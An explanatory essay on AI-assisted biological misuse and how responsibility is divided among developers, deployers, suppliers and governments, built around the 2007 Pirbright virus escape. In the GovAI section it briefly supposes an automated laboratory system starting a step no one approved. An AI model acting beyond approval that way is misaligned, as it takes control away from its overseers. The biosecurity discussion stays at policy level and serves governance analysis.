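# AI assistance, biological misuse and who is responsible for preventing it

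## How AI could aid biological misuse, and who could prevent it

Biologists use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the literature, plan experiments, work out why a procedure failed, and design proteins and drugs. Most of this work is meant to produce medicines, vaccines and diagnostic tests, but some of these uses could also help someone make a pathogen (a microbe or virus that causes disease) or a toxin more dangerous. Since about 2023, governments, AI companies and biologists have argued over how large this danger is and who is responsible for preventing it.

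Knowledge, tools and materials are called dual-use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A Google DeepMind researcher said, as Chivers reported in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026), that the information an AI system uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models trained on proteins to predict how well variants of the virus would thrive and escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, gives this as an example of how such models help public health, and adds that the same abilities are open to misuse. In a well-known demonstration, researchers used a model built for drug discovery to design toxic molecules instead, and it generated 40,000 in six hours, a figure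 that heads the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to a bioweapon", 2026). The result was only a list of molecules, which is far from a weapon, but it took very little effort to produce.

Dual use makes a model hard to guard against misuse because the wording of a request seldom reveals its purpose. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed five cases of suspect biological use in September 2026, it wrote that intent is difficult to determine, especially when sophisticated actors can hide their motives (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Blanket refusal would also do harm. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* warns that overreaching rules could slow biomedical innovation and that weak ones could permit catastrophic misuse, and it counts both as threats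 to national security.

Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to, or escape of, dangerous biological material, for example through a worn filter. Biosecurity means preventing theft, diversion or deliberate misuse of such material or of dangerous knowledge. Most public worry about AI concerns biosecurity, but AI also affects the risk of accidents. Chan and colleagues note that an automated laboratory with a badly specified goal could make something hazardous even if nobody intended harm. They add that the published record shows no such failure in a real laboratory so far.

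### Chat assistants and design tools

"AI" here covers two kinds of software. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text. They explain, summarise and troubleshoot in ordinary language. Biological design tools are trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genetic sequences, and predict the shapes of molecules or propose new ones. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structure, has produced more than 200 million predictions. Before 2020, working out the shape of a single protein in the laboratory could take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in February 2026.

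The reporter who wrote that article has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database, and understood little of the results. For now, then, design tools mostly help people who already know what to ask and how to interpret the answer. That may change, because developers are connecting chat interfaces to design software, and AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) can operate specialised tools for users who could not do so themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, found little research on how much these connections widen access, and judged the effect on overall risk unclear.

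The two kinds of software also call for different safeguards. A developer can train a chat assistant to decline a harmful request. A model that takes in and puts out genetic sequences has no conversation in which to decline, so Chan and colleagues argue that protection has to come from outside the model, through the choice of training data, checks on its output and, above all, control over who may use it. One survey in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools.

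The abilities of design tools are easy to exaggerate. Predicting a protein's shape, improving an existing protein, designing a new one, writing a whole genome and producing a living, harmful organism are separate achievements, and success at one does not imply success at the next. Researchers have used genome models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs were viable in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and experiments confirmed the design.

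### What has held biological weapons back

Biological attacks are very rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in recorded history. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Part of the reason is that attackers have little motive to choose biological weapons. Biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience told Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI that these weapons are hard to time, hard to aim, and dangerous to the attacker's own side. Olvera writes in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that a bomb or a gun is cheaper and more predictable for nearly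 any goal. AI also makes those other weapons easier to use, so it does not obviously make attackers more likely to choose biological ones.

For someone who does want a biological weapon, the obstacles fall into six broad kinds, and AI advice bears on them very unequally.

AI helps most with knowledge. Much of the relevant science is already on the internet, but a chat assistant gathers it, explains it and fits it to the user's situation faster than the user could with a search engine. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, called this "a pretty stark qualitative difference" in an interview with Transformer. The assistant's answers can be wrong, which matters most for beginners because they cannot tell which ones are.

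Whether AI can help with practical skill is disputed. Specialists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that people learn by doing or from a mentor and can hardly put into writing; Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* includes muscle memory and sense memory. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University researcher who studies biological weapons programmes, takes her evidence from the Soviet Union. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan received samples and extensive written protocols for an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had designed, but still took five years to achieve production. The gaps in knowledge closed only when scientists from the institute came to work beside the plant's staff, and adapting the process to the local equipment, conditions and expertise took years of further testing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons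 Policy* concludes that written instructions, from an AI model or anywhere else, convey only part of what their writers know. Some of the rest is knowledge that a team holds collectively and that is lost when the team breaks up.

In a test that SecureBio built to probe hands-on knowledge, however, an OpenAI model from 2025 did better than 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. Götting suggests that some of what people call tacit knowledge may be a mass of scattered facts, which a person needs years of experience to hold together but a model does not. Both views can be partly right, since a model may identify what went wrong while the user still lacks the manual skill to do the work. The test measured answers without requiring anyone to carry them out.

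No chat assistant can supply materials. Its advice may help a buyer to plan, but a supplier still decides whether to sell. Panjabi (2026) writes in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that a person needs synthesised DNA, equipment and a physical laboratory, and that AI "has not yet dissolved those barriers". Automated laboratories that take instructions over the internet could eventually make facilities less of an obstacle. The Belfer Center already describes the physical bottlenecks as weakening, but Transformer reported in February that much biological engineering was still too complex to automate fully.

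The role of organisation in making biological weapons receives less attention than it deserves. Turning a biological agent into a weapon requires different specialists at different stages, and their work has to fit together. Secrecy makes this harder because covert programmes tend to adopt management practices that hinder learning. AI can improve planning and coordination, but the historical evidence Ben Ouagrham-Gormley presents suggests that it cannot replace a team that has learned to work together.

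AI shortens reading, planning and diagnosis, but it doesn't speed up the experiments themselves, and someone must still check the results in the lab. This work takes time, which gives the authorities longer to notice it. The mere prospect of an inspection or police visit led programmes in Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to stop work for a while or move equipment.

### Novices, scientists and states

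How much an AI model helps depends on who is using it. This help is usually called uplift, meaning how much better a person does a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Novices start with almost nothing and gain mainly information. People with some university biology may gain more than novices because they ask sharper questions and can judge the answers. Experts gain speed and breadth, or help moving into a neighbouring field. State programmes probably gain least in relative terms, since they already have specialists and equipment, but Chan and colleagues note that even a modest improvement could matter more for them. Insiders at legitimate laboratories are a separate group, because they have already passed the checks that would stop a stranger, and an AI model's safeguards do less to hold them back.

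Specialists disagree about which of these people to worry about. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed feared sophisticated actors more than novices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has stressed the threat from "malicious (but otherwise average) people", of whom there may be many. In an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over a hundred national security specialists, respondents likewise said AI's main threat was that it lowers barriers for less skilled actors and states, Bettelheim and Owens reported. The disagreement matters in practice because a filter that refuses dangerous questions may be enough to stop a novice, but a trained virologist can give a legitimate reason for asking, which may well be true.

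### How large experts think the risk is

Statements from 2026 range from alarm to open doubt. Bill Gates warned that AI had crossed several thresholds during the year, including the capability for biological attack. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) had made the stronger claim that existing models can already guide motivated users to develop such weapons. In the Institute for Security and Technology survey, a combined 70% of respondents believed that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years.

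Several well-placed people take a middle position. In an interview for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 study by the research institute RAND, said that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Panjabi, who led biosecurity work at the White House under President Biden, accepts that a line has been crossed in design and is watching for the next one in the laboratory, where someone would have to turn a design into a physical thing. Anthropic took its own five cases as evidence that state actors of concern were doing significant dual-use research and evading the company's controls, but said they did not show an imminent threat.

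Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks current assessments exaggerate the risk because they examine one stage of a long process. Olvera is also doubtful, and adds that the practitioners who know most seldom write in public, which leaves the public discussion to advocacy groups with reasons to stress the worst case. MIT Technology Review reported in September that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient.

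The most alarmed assessments in this range rely largely on written tasks such as plans, test questions and troubleshooting, while the most doubtful rely largely on the history of weapons programmes that ended before these models existed and on laboratory trials with models that developers have since replaced. Direct evidence is scarce and will remain so for some time, because a realistic experiment could itself break the law or a treaty, states classify much of what they know, and past attacks are too few to show which obstacle stopped people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several major developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. There is fairly good evidence that AI now helps more with knowledge and planning than with physical work.

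### The parties between a model and a harm

Several parties stand between the training of a model and any injury, and each controls something different. The developer trains the model and decides how to release it. The developer can also test for dangerous abilities, build in refusals, and install classifiers, which are automatic filters that judge whether a request or answer falls in a forbidden category. A deployer offers or runs someone else's model in its own product, platform or workplace. Examples include a cloud company that resells access and a firm that builds a laboratory assistant on another firm's model. The deployer often knows the customer better than the developer does. If a developer publishes a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, users can run it without a deployer.

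The user asks for help and decides what to do with it. Many users work for a university, company or institute, which hires them, provides the laboratory and approves the experiments. These institutions rely on suppliers, in particular the companies that make DNA and RNA to order. In 2010 the US government issued voluntary guidance that asked these companies to screen orders and customers. Edward You (2026), in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI*, recalls working on it for the FBI. The group had to determine what people were ordering and why, but it did much less on intent, which required understanding human behaviour. AI developers now face the same imbalance between assessing what people request and assessing their intent.

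Governments set the rules for everyone else, fund much of the research, and run the public health services that would have to respond to an outbreak. The US government has so far left much of the work of prevention to the companies. A voluntary accord that leading AI firms signed with President Trump in autumn 2026 calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. Panjabi objects that the accord lets the firms largely decide which safeguards to use and when a risk is serious enough to act on, and proposes instead that everyone agree in advance on observable warning signs and a fixed response to each.

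No party sees every step toward misuse. A developer may see a worrying conversation but not know whether the user has a laboratory. A DNA company sees an order but not the conversation behind it, and a university may see neither. This is the practical argument for dividing duties among them, as proposals from 2026 do. RAND's August study sets out nine measures, from control over sensitive data and materials to better preparation for outbreaks. Chan and colleagues assign separate obligations to eight kinds of actor, including equipment makers and research funders. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) observe in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* that researchers have put far more work into measuring the danger than into practical steps against it.

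### Five kinds of responsibility

Calling a party "responsible" can mean several things. Suppose a university rents a chat assistant from a reseller, a researcher there uses it for work the university never approved, and people fall ill.

Moral responsibility concerns what each party ought to have done, whatever the law requires. The researcher is the obvious person to blame, but a developer that ignored clear warnings would also deserve some blame.

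Contractual responsibility comes from promises. The developer's terms bind the reseller, the reseller's terms bind the university, and an employment contract binds the researcher. Someone who breaks these agreements can lose an account or a job. The people who fell ill signed none of these contracts and can seldom enforce them.

Regulatory responsibility is owed to a public authority and can arise before any harm occurs. For example, a laboratory that skips a required review may face a fine or lose its funding even if no one gets sick.

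Civil responsibility, or liability, means having to compensate the people injured. Only some legal rules require victims to prove carelessness first, and lawyers disagree about which rule suits AI.

Criminal responsibility means punishment by the state. For serious offences, prosecutors usually have to prove intention, knowledge or recklessness, which is much easier to do against a malicious user than against a company whose product the user abused.

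One kind of responsibility can exist without the others. Anthropic banned the accounts in its five cases under its terms of service, and a ban does not establish whether the user broke a law. Likewise, a developer can comply with every regulation and still act badly.

### Four questions for dividing the duty

Four questions help to decide where a duty should lie in a particular case.

Blame and negligence both depend on what a party knew or should have known about the risk of harm, and this differs between parties. A developer that tests its models may know about a dangerous ability in general, while only a colleague might notice that a particular researcher is behaving strangely.

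Many legal theories now place the duty to prevent a harm on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this idea famous in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The reasoning is that this party will then take the precaution, and society will spend the least on accidents and their prevention combined. Cost here includes lost benefits, such as a vaccine project blocked by mistake by a filter meant to stop biological misuse.

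In a hypothetical case, misuse causes an expected loss of $20 million a year. A check by the DNA supplier costs $2 million and halves the loss, for a total cost of $12 million. A filter by the developer costs $6 million and removes three quarters of the loss, for a total of $11 million. The supplier's precaution is cheaper, but the developer's results in a lower total cost. If the two work independently, using both costs $8 million and leaves a loss of $2.5 million, for the lowest total, $10.5 million. There may therefore be no single least-cost avoider, and sharing the duty can be the efficient choice. The cheapest precaution may also lie outside AI. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the "vast majority" of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI.

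One way to assign responsibility is by who benefits from the activity. It seems unfair for a company to keep the income from a risky product while strangers suffer the injuries. This argument has limits in biology because patients everywhere gain from medical research, so the public has a reason to pay part of the cost.

A lone attacker may be the person most to blame but own almost nothing with which to pay for the damage. A large developer or an insurer could pay far more, but a serious pandemic would cost more than either could cover. Governments and victims would then have to pay, though most of the victims would have had no say in the activity that caused the damage.

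## The 2007 Pirbright virus escape and what laboratory accidents teach about AI

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out among cattle in Surrey, in southern England, and investigators traced the virus to a nearby laboratory site. Nobody fell ill, because the virus harms livestock, not people. Although AI played no part, the case is relevant to AI because several organisations shared responsibility for containing the virus, each depended on the others' precautions, and official reviewers later published what each had known and how they had argued over costs.

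### A leak from the drains

Two main organisations worked at the Pirbright site. The Institute for Animal Health, funded mostly by the government, studied and diagnosed livestock diseases. Merial, a multinational drug company, made vaccines on land it sub-leased from the institute. The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), a public research funder, owned the whole site and sponsored the institute. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) licensed both the institute and Merial to handle the virus.

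Iain Anderson reviewed the government's response at the prime minister's request. His report, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), recounts that a vet examined sick cattle at a Surrey farm early on 3 August. By that evening the institute had confirmed the disease and the government had banned the movement of livestock throughout Great Britain. The next day the institute's scientists identified the strain. No other site in the country was known to hold it, so their own became the main suspected source, and Merial voluntarily stopped production. On 8 September the chief veterinary officer declared the outbreak over, but four days later tests confirmed another case. The virus eventually reached eight premises, and the last export restrictions stayed in force until 31 December.

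Defra put its own costs at £47 million and the livestock industry's at £100 million, and had yet to work out the loss to the rest of the economy. This was a small outbreak; a 2001 epidemic of the same disease, which did not start in a laboratory, cost the country about £8 billion.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, led the investigation of the site. Both organisations treated their liquid waste with chemicals, then sent it through old underground pipes to a final treatment plant that the institute ran. Some live virus could survive the chemicals, so the pipes had to be as leakproof as the laboratories. The HSE's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) describes cracked pipes, tree roots growing through them and unsealed manholes. Heavy rain in July may have helped bring the virus out. At the time, construction vehicles were moving soil near the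 drains, with few controls and incomplete records, and some then drove past the first infected farm. The HSE judged this combination to be the likely link between the site and the farm.

Brian Spratt, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, chaired a separate review of the British sites that worked with the virus. His report, *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities* (2007), reached the same explanation but put more stress on its gaps. Spratt noted that nobody had clear evidence of live virus in the soil around the pipes. If the pipes leaked in July, they had probably leaked for months or years without causing an outbreak, so something unusual must have happened that summer. The outbreak strain differed from Merial's stock at five positions in its genetic sequence and from the institute's at six, which is too small a difference to say for certain whose virus it was. Merial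 was the more likely source because it grew the virus in batches of 6,000 litres, whereas the institute used small amounts in experiments.

Neither investigation found signs of malice. The weak point was the plumbing. The expensive safety features inside the laboratories, such as air filters and the low air pressure that keeps germs from drifting out, had no defects that could explain the escape.

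### Four years of letters

People at Pirbright knew the pipes were old. The institute, Merial, Defra and the BBSRC exchanged letters about replacing them from 2003. According to Spratt, progress was slow because the parties had not settled the cost, the specification or how much of the pipe was Merial's responsibility, and because a larger plan to rebuild the site kept changing. The institute's biological safety officer spent four years trying to get agreement on the money. Spratt saw "a lack of urgency and ownership of risk at all levels", and suspected that nearly 50 years without an infection on the surrounding farms had made people complacent.

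Alongside the quarrel over money, Merial and the institute failed to share information. Merial's site director told Spratt's team that live virus was very likely to be entering the pipe. The institute ran the treatment plant at the other end, but its safety officer did not know that Merial thought this. Merial's site director was also its lead safety officer, so the person responsible for safety also faced commercial pressure. The head of the HSE told Anderson he was "shocked at the gulf of communication" between the two neighbours.

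The site's history partly explains this. Vaccine production and research had once been a single operation, so a shared drain made sense. Merial's business then grew until it produced far more waste than the drains were designed for, and nobody redesigned them.

An organisation could follow the rules while the site as a whole remained unsafe. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) recorded the HSE's finding that Merial had complied with its duty to pre-treat its waste. Yet the HSE also thought live virus had probably entered the drains from Merial's plant. Paul Logan, who led the HSE investigation, said that the drains, their maintenance and their records all fell short of the standard for the most dangerous animal diseases. In Process Engineering's *Foot & Mouth outbreak linked to process failings*, the chemical engineer Keith Plumb concluded that such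 a virus should be destroyed in the building where people handle it. That would have removed the handover between neighbours. Spratt similarly recommended that each organisation become responsible for all of its own safety.

### A regulator that was also a customer

Defra issued the licences, inspected the site and bought much of the institute's research. Spratt put Defra's share of the work at the institute's Pirbright laboratory at about 65%, while Anderson's figures for 2007–08 show that Defra provided 43% of the laboratory's income. Defra was the largest customer on either figure. It also bought vaccine from Merial, and its chief veterinary officer sat, in a personal capacity, on the institute's governing body.

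The government asked Sir Bill Callaghan to examine this arrangement. The problem was that Defra relied on the institute in every emergency, so it had a strong interest in keeping the institute open whatever an inspection found. Callaghan (2007), in *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens*, did not question the integrity of any official.

Too few staff and weak sanctions made the conflict worse. Less than half of one veterinary official's time went on regulating all the laboratories in the top category for animal diseases, according to the 2008 *Sixth Report* of the House of Commons Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills. The HSE unit that inspected laboratories working on human diseases had 26 staff, 15 of them specialist inspectors. Defra's only real sanction was to withdraw a licence, which would have shut down work the country needed.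 Local authorities could prosecute, but the maximum fine was £5,000 and Callaghan knew of no case in which they had. When Defra had doubts about the institute, it issued licences for shorter periods.

Defra's inspector knew that a heat treatment plant had gone out of service in 2003, that a chemical process had replaced it as a stopgap, and that live virus was probably reaching the drains. He trusted the final treatment plant to deal with it. Anderson found that the department had come to accept this as a "tacit risk" and had never formally reported it to senior managers. When Merial asked for Defra's view on a plan to replace part of the drainage in 2004, an official replied that he was not competent to comment on the specification.

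Callaghan concluded that an independent regulator would at least have checked that the drains worked and considered taking action. Defra officials disputed this before the Commons committee, arguing that the site's managers were responsible for safety. But the committee thought the regulator's failings appeared to have contributed.

Later events support Callaghan. After the outbreak, the government made better drains a condition of returning Merial's licence, which Merial had back by 6 November 2007. On 19 November a faulty valve at Merial's plant released live virus into the drains again, and this time the drains contained it. The parties had argued for four years about work on the pipes, but once production depended on it, they made the pipes safe enough in about three months. Communication had improved less. The institute told Anderson that, at the time of the November leak, it had not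 heard that Merial was producing vaccine again, although the new licence required the two to agree on how they would share information.

The HSE took over inspection and enforcement on 28 April 2008. Defra continued to issue the licences, so the government only partly separated the roles.

### What the farmers could recover

In October 2008 fourteen livestock farmers sued the institute, Merial and Defra. They alleged negligence, nuisance and liability under the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case about dangerous things that escape from a person's land. Seven of the farmers had lost animals when officials culled infected or suspected herds. The other seven had healthy animals but lost money because the restrictions stopped them from moving or exporting their stock.

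Tugendhat (2009), a judge's ruling on legal costs in *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors*, records that the institute and Merial paid the farmers with culled herds everything they claimed. They paid on the last working day before a hearing, without admitting liability. Their lawyers had explained that neither would admit liability because each believed that any liability belonged to one of the other defendants. By the time of the payment, the farmers had incurred legal costs of about £430,000.

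The farmers with healthy animals received no compensation, for reasons set out in a case note by Old Square Chambers (2009), whose barristers represented the institute. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that the institute, Merial or both had carelessly let the virus out. Even so, most of the losses were purely financial, and English law generally refuses compensation for financial loss that follows from damage to someone else's property. A few losses might have counted as physical damage, such as when animals grew too fat for slaughter while they waited on the farm, but these were too indirect because they came from the government's restrictions and not from the virus itself. If the farmers could recover such losses, so could hauliers, slaughterhouses and auctioneers, with no clear limit on who else could claim. A court had already rejected auctioneers' claims on this ground in 1966,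 after an earlier foot-and-mouth outbreak.

As a result, no court decided who was to blame for the escape. The case also showed that victims may have no legal right to compensation for much of the harm. A human pandemic would do much of its damage through closed businesses and travel bans, and these farmers had to bear losses of that kind themselves.

### The four questions at Pirbright

Knowledge, cheap prevention, benefit and ability to pay did not coincide in one party.

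Merial knew that live virus was probably leaving its plant. It did not control the shared section of pipe, but it controlled what went in and could have tested whether its treatment worked on the kind of waste it produced. Spratt found that neither Merial nor Defra had any data on this. Merial also profited directly from the vaccine and, with worldwide sales of more than $2 billion in 2006, could easily pay for damage on this scale.

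The institute knew the pipes were in poor condition but did not know what was running through them. It ran the treatment plant, so it was in the best position to notice a leak, but it had to ask others for the money to prevent one. The known costs of the outbreak were more than twelve times the £11.6 million income that its Pirbright laboratory expected for 2007–08.

The BBSRC owned the land, funded the institute and took part in the correspondence about the pipes. It was better placed than the institute to pay for repairs or press the others to pay. Its role was so entangled with everyone else's that Callaghan's team was "somewhat baffled" by the relationships, even after visiting the site and interviewing the people in charge.

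A Defra inspector knew about the problem, but senior managers did not. The department's cheapest precaution was to make the licence conditional on sound drains, as the government did in the autumn. Defra benefited from the diagnostic work and the vaccine supply, and taxpayers covered a large part of the loss through the department.

The farmers also benefited from the work at Pirbright, which protected their herds, but they had no way to know about the leak or stop it.

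Spratt declined to apportion blame. For the future, Callaghan placed the main responsibility on the top managers of each laboratory. He rejected the suggestion that a national regulator should share the risk when the work is of national importance, because this would compromise the regulator's independence. He also wanted every shared site to have a "controlling mind", a person or body with final responsibility for the whole. A sensible division of labour at Pirbright would have had Merial clean its own waste, the institute maintain the pipe with money from Merial and the BBSRC, and Defra stop production until both had happened. Most of the powers this required already existed, but no organisation was obliged to act first.

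### Other accidents, and the trouble with rates

Viruses had escaped from laboratories before. Callaghan mentions a 1960 outbreak on a farm close to Pirbright, which people attributed to the laboratory, and outbreaks in Denmark in 1982 and 1983, which investigators traced to a laboratory on the Baltic island of Riems. The most serious British escape was of smallpox, from a laboratory in Birmingham in 1978. The Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills recalled that it caused the country's last fatal case of the disease.

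The two known outbreaks near Pirbright, in 1960 and 2007, average about one every 24 years, but this figure is close to useless as a forecast. It counts only escapes that caused visible disease, and the pipes may have leaked for years without anyone noticing. It covers one site, where the amount of virus grew enormously over the period. It also depends on people recognising the source, which is much easier for a strain that no longer circulates in nature. Rates for laboratories in general are also distorted by differences in reporting, because a country or institution that reports every minor accident will look more dangerous than one that reports none.

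Even a reliable accident rate would not be enough to predict how many accidents would happen if more people did this kind of work. Suppose 100 laboratories each have a serious accident once in 50 years, or two accidents a year in total. If cheap AI assistance brings in another 200 laboratories, and the newcomers have accidents twice as often because they lack experience, the total rises to ten a year. Accidents have grown fivefold while the number of laboratories has tripled, although the original laboratories are as safe as before. These numbers are invented, but people who study AI and biosafety worry about this mechanism.

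### GovAI's biosafety agenda

Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should give more attention to accidents and errors. They make this case in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, an August 2026 technical report from GovAI, a research organisation that studies how society should govern AI.

They start from three observations. Laboratory accidents are a persistent and well-documented source of harm in both legitimate research and secret weapons programmes. AI is making advanced biological work easier and increasing the number of people who attempt it, which may raise the total risk of accidents. AI may also spread this work to what they call "gray zone" actors, whose intentions are harmless or unclear but who handle dangerous material at the edge of the usual rules or outside them. Examples include poorly funded laboratories,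 hobbyists and newcomers without safety staff.

The usual division between careless professionals and malicious outsiders leaves out people in the gray zone, such as hobbyists who mean no harm but lack a suitable workspace. A filter for bad intent will not flag these hobbyists, and biosafety inspectors will not visit them because they are not on any list. Sudarshan and Hersman also see a security benefit in training, containment and incident reports, which make it easier to notice work outside the rules, including work by the few people who mean harm.

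GovAI is cautious in forecasting how much AI will add to the number of accidents. The evidence that accidents already happen regularly is much stronger.

GovAI proposes four next steps, including that developers ask for proof of biosafety standards before giving a user managed access to models with high-risk biological abilities, and that suppliers of other controlled tools do the same. Such proof may not be enough, since both organisations at Pirbright held valid licences on the day the virus escaped. Certificates would therefore need to be backed by inspections of the premises. This check would also miss gray zone actors who use models that need no permission, although it would give the more ambitious of them a reason to bring their laboratories up to standard.

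Insurers, research funders and investors would consider biosafety before committing money. This could have helped at Pirbright, where the people who understood the danger did not control the budget. A funder can achieve more by refusing to pay for new experiments until the drains are repaired than a safety officer can by writing letters.

GovAI wants self-driving laboratories, where software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, to have standards for physical containment and agreed conditions under which work stops until someone has reviewed it. People under commercial pressure tend to put off the decision to stop, and these conditions would settle it in advance.

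The remaining proposal is a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology, classified under a common scheme. It would build on existing systems such as the US Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The register would cover more organisations and more kinds of AI-supported work than those systems do.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Pirbright's second leak was a near miss because the virus entered the drains and stayed there. The inspector also knew that live virus was probably in the pipes in earlier years, which was a similar warning, but he trusted the final treatment plant and nobody formally raised the matter with senior managers. In AI-supported work, a near-miss report might describe a chat assistant that gave unsafe handling advice that a colleague happened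 to catch, or an automated system that began a step no one had approved.

People will report such things only if they can bear the consequences. Spratt found that staff at Pirbright logged minor accidents, apparently without anyone reproaching them. Some years later the institute, by then renamed the Pirbright Institute, reported several breaches of its own licence. The HSE prosecuted, the institute pleaded guilty, and a court fined it £22,000, although no virus had escaped. The prosecution showed that the HSE, the new regulator, was willing to use its powers, as Defra had not been. It also gave other laboratories a reason to hesitate before reporting their own breaches. Anyone who sets up a register for AI and biology will have to decide whether a prompt and honest report protects the organisation that makes it, and AI developers will want to know whether injured people could later use the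 entries in court.

### Safety levels for AI models

The best-known link between laboratory safety and AI is a system of levels. In the United States, health authorities describe four biosafety levels, each of which adds stricter working practices, equipment and building features to the one below. Britain's HSE similarly sorts germs into four hazard groups, from those unlikely to make people ill to those that cause severe disease, are likely to spread and usually have no effective treatment. The aim is to match precautions to the danger, so a laboratory with a deadly virus must have an airlock that a school laboratory does not need.

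Anthropic adopted this idea in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about what it would do as its models became more capable. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which the company said were loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels. Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave information that was too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine's results. Level 3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic put off defining the higher levels.

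Each level came with safeguards against misuse by the model's users and against theft of the model. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protection. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require this, but it could no longer rule that out, mainly because of the help the model might give with biological and other mass-casualty weapons.

The borrowed scheme has the advantage of making a company say which abilities would trigger which precautions before it is under pressure to release a finished product. But the original scheme has problems. Foot-and-mouth virus belonged in the highest category under the rules for animal diseases and in the lowest under the rules for human ones. A level therefore depends on whom the scheme is meant to protect, and an AI model that scores low for one danger may score high for another. Safety specialists also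 told the Commons committee they worried that organisations would put too many organisms in the top category and so make people less alert to the truly dangerous ones. The most serious problem is that a level only specifies the protection required, and an inspection is needed to show whether it is in place. At Pirbright, the pipes decayed for years while the rules for the top category applied.

Biosafety levels also rest on different evidence from Anthropic's levels for AI models. Doctors and vets have watched most of these organisms infect people or animals, often for decades, and in Britain an independent committee advises on how they are classified. Anthropic wrote its own levels, tests its own models and decides which level applies. A model's abilities are harder to determine than a virus's, since a user can connect the same model to new software that lets it do more than the developer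 saw in testing.

### What carries over to AI

The lesson about divided duties applies best to AI. The leak lay between Merial's chemical treatment and the institute's treatment plant, so some of the virus never reached the plant, and the site had less protection than its two apparent layers suggested. Layers help only when whatever gets through one must also go through the next. The same test applies to a developer's filter, a reseller's customer checks and a DNA company's screening of orders. Each party may do its own job well and assume that another has covered the gap.

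Callaghan's remedy is only partly available in AI. One controlling mind can run a laboratory site because the site is a single, enclosed place. A developer in California, a reseller in Europe and a university in Asia have no common manager, and no single government has power over all three. But they can still share what they know. Merial's site director needed only to tell the institute's safety officer what he later told Spratt. A developer could tell its resellers which dangerous abilities it found in testing and which safeguards it has not tested in their kind of product.

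Neglected upkeep is also likely to recur. Pirbright's drains suited an earlier, smaller operation, and Merial's waste treatment had never been tested on the thickest part of the waste. Nearly fifty years without an outbreak on neighbouring farms was little evidence of the state of the pipes. AI safeguards become outdated in a similar way when a developer designs a filter for short chat questions and customers begin to use the model for long projects with many steps. The filter shows no visible damage, so someone has to retest it whenever the model or its uses change. Retesting is dull and brings in no revenue, and a long period without incidents makes it look unnecessary.

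A ministry that buys AI services from a developer, promotes the national AI industry and judges whether the developer's models are safe would have conflicting roles, as Defra did, even if every official were honest. A company has a similar conflict if the person who approves a release is also answerable for sales. Spratt recommended that Merial separate the jobs of site director and safety officer at Pirbright, an inexpensive reform that an AI company could copy directly.

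### Where the comparison fails

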